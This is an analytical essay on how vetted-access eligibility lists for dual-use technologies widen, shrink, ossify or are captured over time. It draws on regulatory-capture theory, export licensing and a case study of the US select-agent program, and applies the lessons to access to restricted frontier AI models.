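# How eligibility lists for restricted dual-use technologies change after launch, and what this predicts for access to frontier AI

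## What an eligibility list is and how to tell which way it is moving

A vetted-access regime lets only approved people and organisations use something that could do serious harm. Governments run such regimes for dangerous microbes, goods with military uses, classified information and confidential records about individuals. AI companies have run them for their strongest models since 2026. Many of the restricted things are dual-use, meaning they have both legitimate and harmful uses. For example, a laboratory needs the anthrax bacterium to develop a vaccine, but a terrorist might want it for an attack.

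Each regime keeps an eligibility list, which consists of the people, organisations or destinations approved to use the restricted technology and the rules for joining and leaving. After launch, the list can widen, shrink, or stay the same while the technology and its users change, and existing members can gain influence over who else gets in. The older lists have decades of history, which may offer hints about access to frontier AI. But that history is easy to misread, mostly because people tend to quote the number of members, which can fall for opposite reasons.

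### The parts of a regime

The American regime for dangerous pathogens has all the usual parts. Its item list, the set of restricted things, contains several dozen microbes and toxins, including Ebola virus and ricin. Its gatekeeper, the body that decides who is on the eligibility list, is the Federal Select Agent Program, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture run together. The entry criteria are the requirements for joining that list. A laboratory must describe its rooms, staff and planned work, inspectors then visit, and the FBI checks the records of each person who will have access.

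The federal regulation, eCFR's *Registration and related security risk assessments*, limits each certificate to one physical location, particular agents and particular activities, for at most three years. A laboratory that wants to add a pathogen must first apply for an amendment. A laboratory leaves the list when it lets its certificate lapse, when it asks to withdraw, or when the regulator revokes the certificate. Under the rule reprinted in CustomsMobile's *Administrative review*, a laboratory has 30 days to appeal a refused registration, and an individual has 180 days to appeal a refusal of personal access. The Secretary of Health and Human Services, whose department helps run the program, decides these appeals.

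A member already on the list is an incumbent, and so is a firm already established in the field that the gatekeeper governs.

Other regimes arrange these parts differently. In export licensing, for example, a firm that wants to ship a controlled good or technology abroad applies for permission, usually to send particular goods to a particular buyer. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides on these applications. It also keeps an Entity List of foreign parties to whom exporters may not ship without a licence, so a longer Entity List means narrower access. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* records that the agency added 142 names in 2025, which reduced the number of buyers who could get American technology freely.

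A security clearance is a government's finding that a person may see classified information up to a given level. In the United States, an approved body, such as an agency or a cleared company, must sponsor an applicant before vetting can begin.

Research data enclaves are secure settings, physical or remote, in which approved researchers analyse confidential records without removing the raw data. American statistical agencies must all use one application process for such data. The statute, U.S. Code's *Application to access data assets for developing evidence*, and the White House budget office's guidance, OMB (2022), both require common criteria, deadlines and an appeals process.

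Restricted AI models are the newest case. Through its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic relaxes its models' cybersecurity safeguards for vetted security professionals. Access is tiered, and each tier has its own vetting and permitted uses. Rejected applicants may reapply after seven days, but the published rules describe no appeal process.

### Four ways a list can move

An eligibility list expands when more people or organisations could get permission to use the same items if they asked, and contracts when fewer could. This definition counts who could get permission rather than who has it, because a list can lose members without becoming harder to join. Signs of expansion include a gatekeeper dropping a criterion, opening the list to a new class of applicant, or approving more applicants of the same quality than it used to. Signs of contraction include the reverse of these changes,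 as well as revocations and refused renewals.

Ossification means that a list or its criteria stay fixed although the risk, the technology or the legitimate users have changed. A list that stays the same for twenty years because the danger stayed the same has not ossified. Showing ossification requires the date when the gatekeeper last revised the criteria and the date of a later change that should have prompted a revision.

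Capture is the hardest to show. It occurs when incumbents' influence shifts a gatekeeper's decisions towards their interest and away from the public's. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a three-part test. Anyone alleging capture has to give an account of the public interest that evidence could prove wrong, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry, and show that the industry deliberately pushed for the move, hard enough to explain a good part of it. For an eligibility list, this could mean stating in advance whom the list ought to admit, finding that the gatekeeper refuses newcomers as qualified as the incumbents it renews, and tracing those refusals to incumbents' letters, meetings or job offers.

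The third part matters most, because incumbents may profit from strict eligibility rules they never asked for. Carpenter and Moss (2013), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, point out that an agency's decisions can also match an industry's wishes because their interests happen to coincide. A rule that never changes is also weak evidence of capture. When the economist W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large textile firms had stopped asking for changes to American limits on cotton dust, he concluded that they now valued the rule as a barrier to new competitors. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia, a legislature built to make change difficult, or public support for the rule could also explain what he saw. They concede that a test this strict will miss some real cases.

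Complaints from refused applicants are weaker evidence of capture than they look. Yackee (2022), in *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, used data on 41 Food and Drug Administration regulations and guidance documents to argue that organisations are more likely to call a process captured when they have lost. Carpenter suggested in ProMarket that we can infer the public interest from statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. This works tolerably for pathogens, but much less well for a list that a company runs under its own terms.

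### What to count

Eight measures, read together, usually narrow down which way an eligibility list is moving, though each can mislead: the numbers of members, applications, approvals, refusals and withdrawals; the time to decision; newcomers' share of approvals; and the items added to or removed from the item list.

The number of members depends on the unit counted. The pathogen program counts laboratories and individuals separately (230 and 8,902 at the end of 2024), and the two counts could move in opposite directions if fewer, larger laboratories took over the work. Approvals also need to be separated by type, because the program's yearly total for individuals combines new people, renewals and people cleared for a second site. An approval lasts three years, so roughly a third of the 8,902 should come up for renewal in a typical year, and the total could reach nearly 3,000 with no new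 people.

A gatekeeper can also turn people away without formally refusing them. BIS returns an application "without action" when the exporter has not supplied enough information in time. *BIS Best Data Practices*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, found that the average approval rate for exports to China between 2018 and 2022 was above 90% with returned applications left out and 73% with them included. An approval rate is misleading unless its denominator includes every closed application, even those the applicant gave up on.

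Members' departures belong in a separate column, with reasons. The pathogen program publishes reasons, and the laboratories that left in 2024 cited no further need for the listed agents. But a laboratory that dropped a line of research because of the paperwork can truthfully give the same reason, so stated reasons may not show whether the program's requirements led a member to leave.

Averages are most misleading for time to decision. BIS reported an average of 62 days across some 30,500 licence applications in 2025. But in CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey the Washington think tank ran between January and March 2026, 56% of respondents put their own average above 180 days. Both figures may well be right. Many easy cases can hold down an average while hard ones take most of a year, and about two-thirds of the survey's respondents were semiconductor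 firms, most of them selling to China. The useful figures are therefore the median and the slowest tenth of decision times, calculated separately for newcomers and incumbents.

Reported processing times also depend on which days are counted. NCSES, a federal statistics centre, tells reviewers of data-access applications that the countdown pauses while an applicant makes requested changes. An average over finished cases leaves out the unfinished ones, which are often the slowest. Two of the applications pending with the pathogen program in 2024 had arrived in 2019.

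Newcomers' share of approvals is the proportion of new entries that go to applicants with no earlier membership and no tie to a member. A count of new registrations is only a rough substitute because it can include existing members. For example, a pathogen certificate covers a single location, so a university that has been on the list for years may need a new registration when it opens a laboratory across town.

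Changes to the item list can make membership and access move in opposite directions. If the gatekeeper removes a microbe from the item list, laboratories that work only with that microbe can leave the eligibility list and carry on as before, so membership falls while access widens. If the gatekeeper adds a microbe, laboratories that already had it must register, so membership grows although nobody has gained access. The pathogen program revised its item list in January 2025, so a comparison of membership before and after that date needs to account for the change.

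### One list, three ways to lose ten members

The table uses an invented list of 100 laboratories. In an ordinary year, 12 leave and 12 join. The next year ends with 90 members, and the table shows three ways that could happen. In the first, interest in the field has faded. In the second, as many outsiders want access as before, but the gatekeeper refuses most of them. In the third, just as many want access, but most don't apply because they expect to be refused. In all three, the item list stays the same, and every applicant is either a newcomer or a new site or offshoot of an existing member.

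| | Ordinary year | Demand fell | Newcomers refused | Newcomers deterred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members at start | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Members who left | 12 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Applications | 16 | 5 | 16 | 5 |
| Applications from newcomers | 13 | 4 | 13 | 2 |
| Approvals | 12 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Approvals of newcomers | 9 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Refusals | 2 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Applications withdrawn | 2 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
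| Approval rate | 75% | 80% | 25% | 80% |
| Newcomers' share of approvals | 75% | 75% | 25% | 25% |
| Median days to decision | 60 | 60 | 200 | 60 |
| Members at end | 100 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

The head count and the numbers of joiners and leavers can't distinguish the three versions, because they are the same in each. Applications separate falling demand from refusal, since they drop from 16 to 5 when demand falls but hold steady when the gatekeeper is turning people away. The approval rate and the waiting time also help separate the two. Only the two versions in which the gatekeeper restricts entry are contraction in the sense given above, because when demand fell, anyone who would have got in the year before would still have got in.

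Deterrence is harder to detect. Total applications, refusals, the approval rate and the waiting time are all the same as in the version where demand fell, and the approval rate is higher than in the ordinary year. Newcomers' share is the only ratio in the table that reveals deterrence, and with four approvals, the gap between 75% and 25% is a difference of only two laboratories. On a list this small, an analyst would want several years of data before trusting that ratio.

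None of the columns establishes that incumbents have captured the gatekeeper. The numbers would look the same whether it refused seven newcomers because incumbents pressured it or because an accident had exposed a danger in newly built laboratories.

### People who never apply

The eleven newcomers missing from the last column are deterred applicants, people with a legitimate use who do not apply because they expect a refusal or because applying takes more resources than they can spare. Refusal statistics do not count them. CSET describes the same behaviour among exporters, who rarely go to the expense of applying for a licence unless they expect to succeed. A high approval rate may therefore mean that approval is easy to get, or that only people who are sure of getting it apply.

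Economists have studied the problem in bank lending, where they call such people discouraged borrowers. Costly applications make discouragement worse, and so do mistakes by the bank, because they give sound borrowers reason to fear being wrongly refused. Research on the eurozone, summarised in CFA Institute's *Discouraged Borrowers* (2017), found that smaller and younger firms were more reluctant to apply. This is worrying for eligibility lists because newcomers are often small and young.

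However, Han, Fraser and Storey (2009), in *Are good or bad borrowers discouraged from applying for loans?*, found that riskier small American businesses were more likely to be discouraged from applying. They interpreted this as efficient self-selection, in which people who would have been refused didn't apply. In Canada, *Discouraged Borrowers*, by Riding, Legendre and colleagues, found very few discouraged borrowers after accounting for creditworthiness. So not every missing applicant is a loss, and a list meant to keep dangerous people away from pathogens is supposed to deter some applicants. But the comparison with banks probably understates the harm in one respect, because a borrower who fears one bank can try another, while a laboratory that fears the pathogen program has no other program to apply to.

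Deterred applicants don't appear on an eligibility list, so researchers have to look for them elsewhere. The CSIS survey found that several exporters had stopped pursuing some business altogether because licensing times had become too unpredictable. But it rested on 31 substantive answers, and 94% of the firms had more than 500 employees, so it was unlikely to include a small company that had given up on exporting. A better survey would start from everyone working in the field, for instance authors of papers or holders of grants, and ask those not on the list whether they had thought of applying and what stopped them. It would also check whether they met the criteria, to distinguish useful deterrence of ineligible people from harmful deterrence of eligible ones.

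A change in the rules is another way to test whether applications fell because people lost interest. If a gatekeeper simplifies its form or drops a requirement and many qualified newcomers apply within months, much of the demand was probably there all along. If few apply, interest more likely had fallen, unless the people who had stayed away never heard about the change.

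## Three accounts of what happens to such lists

Three rival accounts explain how eligibility lists change. The first is that they become harder to join, because incumbents and cautious officials keep newcomers out. The second is that they loosen, because the people who sell or use a restricted technology keep winning exemptions. The third is that neither outcome is inevitable and the result depends on the gatekeeper's rules. Much of the evidence comes from airlines, trucking and medicines, so it is better at showing which mechanisms exist than how strongly they affect lists for dangerous technologies.

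### The case that lists harden

The economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. He started from the state's power to coerce, which no private firm has. An industry could use that power to get a cash subsidy, but a subsidy attracts new firms that want a share. Stigler therefore expected that every industry with enough political power would seek control over entry, which keeps those firms out.

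One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines and had not approved a new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Another was interstate trucking, where the number of licensed carriers kept falling even though truckers filed more than 5,000 applications a year for new certificates and the freight the carriers hauled grew enormously.

Stigler took his explanation for why the public puts up with this from Mancur Olson, a theorist of collective action (ProMarket, 2021). A small group with a lot at stake organises more easily than a large group whose members each lose a little. The incumbents on an eligibility list know who they are and what they would lose to a new rival, while the patients who might have benefited from a newcomer's vaccine don't know that the newcomer ever applied.

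Stigler conceded that politics also gives small firms more weight than the market does. Under the American oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%. Those small refiners were already in the business, so the example gives firms still outside little reason to expect similar treatment. A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket put the "as a rule" claim first among the weaknesses of Stigler's article. Carpenter and Moss think airline licensing probably comes closest to meeting their three-part test for capture, but even there they find it hard to prove that industry pressure caused the policy.

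Lists could harden without any lobbying, because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) reports that Sam Peltzman, an economist who extended Stigler's theory, makes this point about rules that may do good overall. The trials that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires are far easier for large drug companies to afford than for small ones, and many smaller American banks closed or merged under the costs of the 2010 financial reforms. Suppose that locks, training and a compliance officer cost a pathogen laboratory 300,000 dollars a year, whatever its size. That is 1% of a 30-million-dollar budget but 30% of a 1-million-dollar budget. The small laboratory may well give up, even if the gatekeeper treats both alike.

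Officials also have their own reasons to refuse. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* argues that the victims of a harmful drug the FDA approved are identifiable and may end up on television, while the victims of its holding back a good drug are almost invisible. A 2016 article in *Regulation*, the libertarian Cato Institute's magazine, calls wrongful refusals the "career-friendly" kind of mistake. Manufacturers seldom complain about them, because they don't want to antagonise the agency or alarm their investors.

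### Blame as a decision rule

A neutral gatekeeper would admit an applicant if the expected harm was below the expected benefit:

*p* × *H* < *B*

Here *p* is the chance of a disaster, *H* is the damage it would do and *B* is the benefit of the applicant's work. A gatekeeper who fears blame for disasters behaves as if the harm were larger by some weight *w*:

*w* × *p* × *H* < *B*

The table shows three invented laboratories. For each, the work is worth $2 million, a disaster would cost $5 billion, and the blame weight is 10.

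| Applicant | Chance of disaster | Expected harm (million dollars) | Neutral gatekeeper | Harm weighted by blame (million dollars) | Gatekeeper who fears blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established laboratory | 1 in 50,000 | 0.1 | Admits | 1 | Admits |
| New laboratory | 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 | Admits | 5 | Refuses |
| Careless laboratory | 1 in 1,000 | 5 | Refuses | 50 | Refuses |

The two gatekeepers disagree only about the new laboratory, and each such refusal costs the public 1.5 million dollars on average. The gatekeeper refuses the new laboratory once the weight passes 4 and the established one once it passes 20. If a scandal pushed the weight up to 25, the gatekeeper would refuse both. So fear of blame should steadily disadvantage newcomers in quiet years and suddenly shrink the list after an accident.

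Official cowardice is too simple an explanation, for two reasons. First, the public may want a weight above 1. Second, the FDA can withdraw a harmful drug, but nobody can recall an escaped virus, and the people it infects never agreed to the risk. Anyone who says a gatekeeper is too cautious therefore needs to say how much caution would be right.

Officials can also be blamed for refusals. In Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter describes investors, financial analysts and patient groups weighing in as an FDA deadline arrives. *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver, 2009) modelled public-spirited officials who make bad decisions to keep interest groups quiet, and found that data from American state utility commissions fitted this model and contradicted the theory of regulatory capture.

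The rule can include this pressure as a second weight, *v*, on the benefit:

*w* × *p* × *H* < *v* × *B*

Suppose the new laboratory belongs to a famous hospital whose complaints would reach the newspapers, so *v* is 5. The weighted benefit is 10 million dollars and the weighted harm is 5 million, so the hospital gets onto the list. An equally safe but unknown start-up would still be excluded, so fear of blame makes a list harder to join mainly for applicants whose complaints would get little attention.

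If the hardening account is right, newcomers' share of approvals should fall over the years, small members should leave first, and waiting times should grow fastest for applicants without a track record or influential contacts. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* raises a version of this worry about Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to restrict Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It argues that keeping access narrow concentrates power over AI in a few companies and probably harms security in the long run. Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (2026) is more favourable to the restriction, which initially gave access to about 50 organisations, and likens it to responsible disclosure, the practice of telling a software maker about a flaw before making it public. Responsible disclosure normally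 ends once the maker has had time to fix the flaw, so a list that worked the same way would have less time to harden.

### Familiar applicants can win without capture

If newcomers fared badly, Stigler would have inferred that incumbents had shaped the rules in their own favour. Carpenter (2004) tested that inference in *Protection without Capture*, using a mathematical model in which the regulator has no favourites and firms have no political influence. In the model, larger and older firms still did better.

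The regulator in the model reviews a drug without knowing how dangerous it is. Trial results arrive over time, and each is a noisy signal of the danger. Approval is effectively irreversible, because a drug that harms people damages the regulator's reputation even if the regulator later withdraws it. The regulator therefore benefits from waiting after the drug first looks acceptable, especially when it knows little about the danger. It approves the drug when its estimate of the danger falls below a threshold that accounts for this benefit.

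Familiarity matters because a drug's danger has two parts, one specific to the drug and one common to everything the firm makes. The regulator can learn about the common part from the firm's earlier products. Suppose the variance of each part, the standard measure of uncertainty, starts at 1. A drug from an unknown firm then starts its review with a total variance of 2. If the firm already has nine approved drugs, the variance of the common part has fallen to 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1, and the total is 1.1. The regulator has less to learn, so on average it approves the drug sooner.

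Carpenter shows that this advantage can extend to a familiar firm whose safety reputation is somewhat worse than average. Such a firm can get faster approval than an unknown firm with an identical drug, as long as its reputation isn't too bad and approval comes early in the review. A gatekeeper may reasonably find a known, moderate risk easier to deal with than an unknown one.

Carpenter also found that the first drug for a disease tends to get the quickest approval. Patients with no treatment press the regulator hard, and most stop once they have one. The biggest slowdown comes between the first drug and the second. He speculates that a small town might treat the first microbrewery to apply for an alcohol licence better than the second, for the same reason. An eligibility list could work this way too. Once a few approved laboratories were making a vaccine the public wanted, few outsiders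 would campaign to add another laboratory.

So a low share of newcomers, even one that falls for years, doesn't establish capture. Carpenter proposes several ways to tell capture from familiarity. The most direct is to compare large and small applicants that have made the same number of earlier applications. If the large applicants' advantage disappears, familiarity probably explained it; otherwise, capture remains possible. A gatekeeper that learns should also respond strongly to applicants' safety records, which capture theory gives no particular reason to expect. Familiarity also depends on officials' memories, so heavy staff turnover should change who benefits from it, although Carpenter suspects that famous firms would lose less because their reputations are public. Early entrants' advantage should depend on how well organised the patients are, rather than the producers.

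Comparing applicants by number of applications has a weakness: every application also brings meetings and phone calls, so controlling for past applications could hide the influence of those contacts. A better test would use newcomers with trustworthy records from elsewhere, such as a laboratory with ten clean years under a foreign regulator. A gatekeeper that only lacked information should welcome such a record, while one protecting incumbents would look for reasons to ignore it.

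Errors may also fall unevenly on large and small applicants. Carpenter and Ting (2007), in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, modelled firms that choose how much to test a product before submitting it. When testing is short, wrongful approvals are more likely for large firms, and wrongful refusals are concentrated among small ones. When testing is long, the pattern reverses. This suggests that a gatekeeper who judges newcomers on thin evidence could unintentionally shut out good ones. Letting newcomers build a record through limited, supervised access might help, but it would do little if the gatekeeper were protecting incumbents on purpose.

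### The case that lists erode

Olson's logic about small, organised groups can also explain pressure to loosen restrictions. Unlike a pathogen laboratory, which may gain from having fewer rivals, a firm that sells restricted goods gains from having more customers. Imagine that an exemption would earn one exporter 50 million dollars a year and create security risks with an expected cost of 66 million, spread over 330 million people at 20 cents each. The exporter can show officials its lost orders and hire lawyers to press the case, while a person who stands to lose 20 cents has little reason to write to a legislator. The exporter's experts can also dispute the 66 million, which is only an estimate. The gatekeeper grants the exemption, and the next applicant cites it as a precedent.

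Carpenter and Moss call the general pattern corrosive capture, in which firms make regulation weaker than the law intended or the public interest would recommend. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, they think this is probably now considerably more common than industry campaigns for more regulation. Firms can unite behind lower costs, whereas an entry barrier helps some of them at the expense of others. Firms may also be able to choose their regulator, as banks do when they adopt a legal form that puts them under the least demanding one.

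The blame rule can produce erosion instead of hardening if the weight on harm falls below 1. This could happen when harm arrives slowly and nobody can trace it to a particular decision. If a machine tool ends up in a foreign weapons programme ten years after its export, few people will remember who approved the licence. With a weight of 0.2, the careless laboratory's expected harm of 5 million dollars counts as only 1 million, so the gatekeeper admits the laboratory for its benefit of 2 million. Erosion should therefore be more common where harm is hard to trace, and hardening more common where a disaster could easily be traced to the approved user.

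The FDA is a standard example for this side too. ProPublica's *FDA Repays Industry by Rushing Risky Drugs to Market* reported that between 2011 and 2015 the agency reviewed new drugs more than 60 days faster, on average, than its European counterpart. One drug whose approval it accelerated, the blood cancer treatment Folotyn, shrinks some tumours but has not been shown to extend lives. European authorities rejected it for lack of evidence. But desperate patients wanted speed too, so quick approvals alone are not good evidence of capture. Deadlines can also lower standards without anyone asking for that. Harvard Magazine reported that Carpenter and his doctoral student Justin Grimmer calculated that doubling the penalty for missing a deadline could increase the size of a regulator's error fourfold or more.

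If lists erode, exemptions should pile up fastest where sellers have the most to gain, and criteria should loosen without new evidence that the risk has fallen. Tightening should come mainly after visible incidents.

For AI, this account rests mostly on reporting about the sellers' incentives. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, published in June 2026, observes that selective access lets both companies make money from their most dangerous models while keeping some control over them. Organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, and the company had just expanded it to more than 200 companies and governments. Competition adds to the pressure to widen access. The trade publication CX Today reported that OpenAI had given nine large British banks access to its cybersecurity model while the country's banks were still waiting for Anthropic's. None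 of this establishes erosion yet, since a company may reasonably start with a small group and widen it as it learns. Clear evidence of erosion would be a company dropping a safeguard or a criterion because a customer threatened to go to a rival.

### The case that the rules decide

The first two accounts describe pressures that exist almost everywhere, so they can't easily explain why some gatekeepers give in and others don't. Carpenter and Moss start from that variation in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. They distinguish weak capture, in which industry influence makes regulation less beneficial but still better for the public than none, from strong capture, in which the public would be better off abolishing or replacing the regime.

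Suppose a list prevents harm worth 100 and costs 60 to run and comply with, for a net benefit of 40. If incumbents' influence wastes 25, the list is still worth 15, so it makes sense to repair it. If their influence wastes 50, the list does 10 more harm than good. Moss and Carpenter suspect that such strong capture is rare, and take this as a sign that ordinary safeguards already work better than people think.

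Some of their support comes from re-examining familiar stories of capture. David Moss and Jonathan Decker studied the record of the Federal Radio Commission's 1927 refusal to widen the band of frequencies open to American broadcasters. They found no evidence for later writers' assumption that established stations had wanted to shut out competitors. Wallach recounts in a review of the book that some broadcasters were among the strongest supporters of expansion, which threatened to make existing radio sets obsolete. *Modeling Partial Agency Autonomy in Public-Health Policymaking* (Cuéllar 2014) describes how the federal food safety inspectorate overcame industry opposition to impose new requirements on meat and poultry. Cuéllar attributes this kind of independence to coalitions of supporters and a reputation for expertise. Neither is strictly a rule, so the case is better evidence that capture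 is avoidable than that any particular procedure prevents it.

Moss and Carpenter's safeguards include public notice and comment on proposed rules, review by courts, independent experts, and official representatives for consumers. They also discuss outside review of an agency's failures to act, which matters for eligibility lists because ossification is a failure to act. Courts help less with this than they appear to, because someone with the legal right to sue has to come forward, and a deterred applicant is unlikely to do so.

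The main problem with this account is that it can explain any outcome. If a list hardens, one can always say afterwards that it had the wrong rules. Testing the account requires naming a rule in advance and predicting its effect, for example that a deadline with automatic escalation will shorten newcomers' waits. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because a gatekeeper that was already independent may be more willing to adopt open procedures. The best evidence would come from a rule that a court or legislature imposed on an existing list, with good records from before and after.

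Several writers on AI access make arguments of this kind. *Gatekeeping the Frontier* (June 2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, accepts that there are reasonable grounds for tiered access but criticises its accountability: who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what recourse people have if they are denied access. It contrasts the European Union's AI Act, which publishes the legal basis on which officials can demand access to a model, with an American executive order that relies on a classified threshold. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the same order, though nominally voluntary, amounts to a licensing system, and that not even the administration seems to know the requirements.

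RUSI also identifies a form of capture that Stigler did not have in mind, in which the state influences a private company acting as gatekeeper. Without a common standard, each AI company has to negotiate with the government alone, and officials can pressure it into changing whom it serves.

### The cruxes

The three accounts disagree on a handful of questions where evidence from older regimes could change someone's mind.

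**Does vetting shrink legitimate use?** If lists harden, small and new users should disappear from a vetted field even while interest in the subject stays strong. If lists erode, there should be little lasting loss, because users with a good case will win exemptions. If rules matter most, the loss should depend on how much vetting costs and how long it takes. Comparing work on restricted items with similar work on unrestricted ones would help test these predictions.

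Long delays in both adding and removing items as technology changes would suggest ossification. If officials remove items quickly when sellers ask but are slow to add dangerous new ones, that looks more like erosion. It also matters whether regular reviews shorten the delays or officials simply renew the existing list.

A sponsor's reputation could help an unknown applicant, and Carpenter's model gives some reason to hope it would. But if the only available sponsors are competitors, or if sponsoring someone is expensive, qualified people may never reach the gatekeeper.

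Those who fear erosion expect more users to mean more misuse, while those who trust rules think that monitoring and limits on what each user can do may replace some of the exclusion. If a regime had admitted many more people without a rise in recorded breaches, that would suggest access can widen safely, provided that its monitoring was thorough enough to find breaches.

**Who should decide who gets access?** A company that sells access earns money from each admission, but outsiders bear much of the harm if an admission goes wrong. A government agency earns nothing from admissions and may take the blame for a disaster, so it has more reason to refuse. A committee of experienced users would understand the work best, but its members would be deciding whether to admit their own competitors. The record can show which mistakes each tends to make, but people who agree on all of this could still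 disagree about who has the right to impose the remaining risk on everyone else.

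## Pathogen laboratories: did registration shrink legitimate research?

The American rules on dangerous pathogens are a good first test of whether vetting shrinks legitimate use, because officials tightened them on known dates and the Federal Select Agent Program publishes its counts. The rules probably drove out some people doing legitimate work. But the FBI rejects very few applicants, and research on two of the most feared pathogens grew after the main laws passed. Most of the loss seems to have come from cost and delay, and it fell hardest on laboratories that couldn't pass the expense on to anyone else.

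### How the rules tightened

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with microbiology training and ties to the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, used a faked letterhead to order three vials of plague bacteria from a culture collection. *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015) recounts that no law barred him from owning them and that he eventually pleaded guilty to wire fraud. Congress responded in 1996 with an act that required the health department to list dangerous agents and control their transfer. The first list had 42 entries. Only laboratories that shipped or received a listed agent had to register, so a laboratory that had simply stored anthrax for decades did not.

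The gap became obvious in 2001, when letters containing anthrax spores killed five people. The FBI asked for the names of all laboratories holding the strain in the letters, and the list it received was probably incomplete. The PATRIOT Act, signed that October, barred "restricted persons" from possessing listed agents. Restricted persons include fugitives, unlawful drug users, people in the country illegally, and anyone convicted of a crime punishable by more than a year in prison. The Bioterrorism Act of 2002 then required laboratories that possessed or used a listed agent to register, added agents that threaten crops and livestock, and introduced the FBI check.

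None of these rules dealt with insiders. The FBI later concluded that the anthrax letters were sent by Bruce Ivins, who had worked at the Army's own infectious disease institute for 30 years. At Texas A&M University, a researcher without approval caught brucellosis in an approved laboratory. *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis* (Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues, 2018) traces the next round of rules, issued in 2012, to these two cases. Those rules put 13 agents, including Ebola virus and the anthrax bacterium, into a new Tier 1. Laboratories holding them needed a third physical barrier, an intrusion alarm, guards or police who could arrive within 15 minutes, and continuing assessments of each worker's suitability.

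Tiers were supposed to help researchers too. In 2009, a federal advisory board had recommended that officials shorten the list of agents or grade it by danger, because the same controls applied to every agent. Laboratories mostly noticed the extra work for Tier 1, the top tier. Researchers below Tier 1 also had to renew their personal approval every three years instead of every five.

The next change came in January 2017, when the program began requiring laboratories to prove that their methods of killing pathogens worked. This followed the Department of Defense's discovery in 2015 that one of its laboratories had been shipping live anthrax for 12 years, believing it was dead. A gatekeeper who fears blame would probably behave roughly like this, tightening rules after each scandal and seldom loosening them in between.

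### How a laboratory and its staff get approved

A laboratory first names a responsible official, who answers for its compliance. It applies to the CDC if the agents threaten people, to the Department of Agriculture if they threaten crops or livestock, and to either if they threaten both people and animals. It also writes plans for security, biological safety and emergencies.

Inspectors then visit the laboratory, which may take one or two people a day if it is simple, or ten people a couple of weeks if it is large. Once the laboratory has fixed any problems they found, the program issues a certificate and the laboratory can acquire the agents. In 2024 the program also approved 960 amendments to existing certificates, more than half of which changed work it had already authorised.

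The FBI separately checks everyone the laboratory names as needing access. Each person supplies identifying information such as fingerprints, and the FBI's Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group searches electronic records for anything that would make them a restricted person. The program grants or refuses access based on the result. The search doesn't assess whether someone is competent or trustworthy. For Tier 1 agents, the employer must judge suitability.

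Very few people fail the FBI check. The Federal Select Agent Program granted 4,210 approvals in 2024 and barred 18 people, or about 0.4%. Seven of the 18 were in the country illegally and six had serious convictions. Four people appealed, and all four lost. From 2015 to 2024, the program barred between 10 and 30 people a year. These figures leave out anyone whose employer never put their name forward, but the check itself probably doesn't keep many scientists out.

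The wait for a background check matters more. Berger and colleagues were told that it could take one to a few months for an American citizen and much longer for a foreigner. Until the check is finished, an approved colleague has to escort the new employee anywhere they could reach a listed agent. Some laboratories stopped hiring foreigners because they couldn't afford to pay people who were unable to work. One large veterinary laboratory, which often employed the spouses of foreign students as technicians, decided not to register partly for this reason.

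### How officials revise the item list

The law requires both departments to review the item list at least every two years. For human diseases, officials must consider how badly the agent harms people, how contagious it is, and whether treatments and vaccines exist. For agricultural agents, they also consider the effect on production and trade. Expert committees from several agencies advise them. The departments then publish a proposal, take comments and issue a final rule. In the latest round, they published the proposals in January 2024 and the final rules in December, and the changes took effect on 16 January 2025.

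Before that, the list had barely changed for a decade. The version in force at the end of 2024 had every entry from the one Morse printed in 2015, plus two more: a variety of *Bacillus cereus* that causes an anthrax-like disease, and laboratory-made hybrids of the viruses behind SARS and COVID-19. Officials had been willing to drop agents earlier. The fungus *Coccidioides immitis*, which they still regulated in the 2000s, was off the list by 2015.

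Ten years without a removal suggests that the list has become rigid, but proof would require an example of an agent that officials kept listed after it became less dangerous, for instance because a good vaccine had arrived. *Trimming tiers*, a 2025 paper, calls for key experiments and thresholds that would let officials reduce the risk of listed agents on the basis of evidence. Without an agreed threshold, officials who fear blame have little reason to remove anything.

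A laboratory can also ask the program to exclude a weakened strain of a listed agent. If the program agrees, anyone may work with that strain without registering. The program received one new request in 2024, for a weakened African swine fever virus, and refused it.

Removing a widely held agent from the list would reduce the number of registrants while making the agent easier to access. For example, three *Brucella* species, which cause brucellosis, were among the agents most often registered with the CDC in 2024.

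### Few laboratories leave, and even fewer join

Morse puts membership of the Federal Select Agent Program at over 400 facilities and more than 13,171 people at the end of 2012. The program's annual reports begin with 2015, when it had 291 registered entities, and the number fell to 276 in 2016. According to the 2023 report, there were 233 in 2021, 234 in 2022 and 226 in 2023. The number rose to 230 by the end of 2024. The program had 8,599 approved people in 2023 and 8,902 in 2024, both about a third below Morse's figure.

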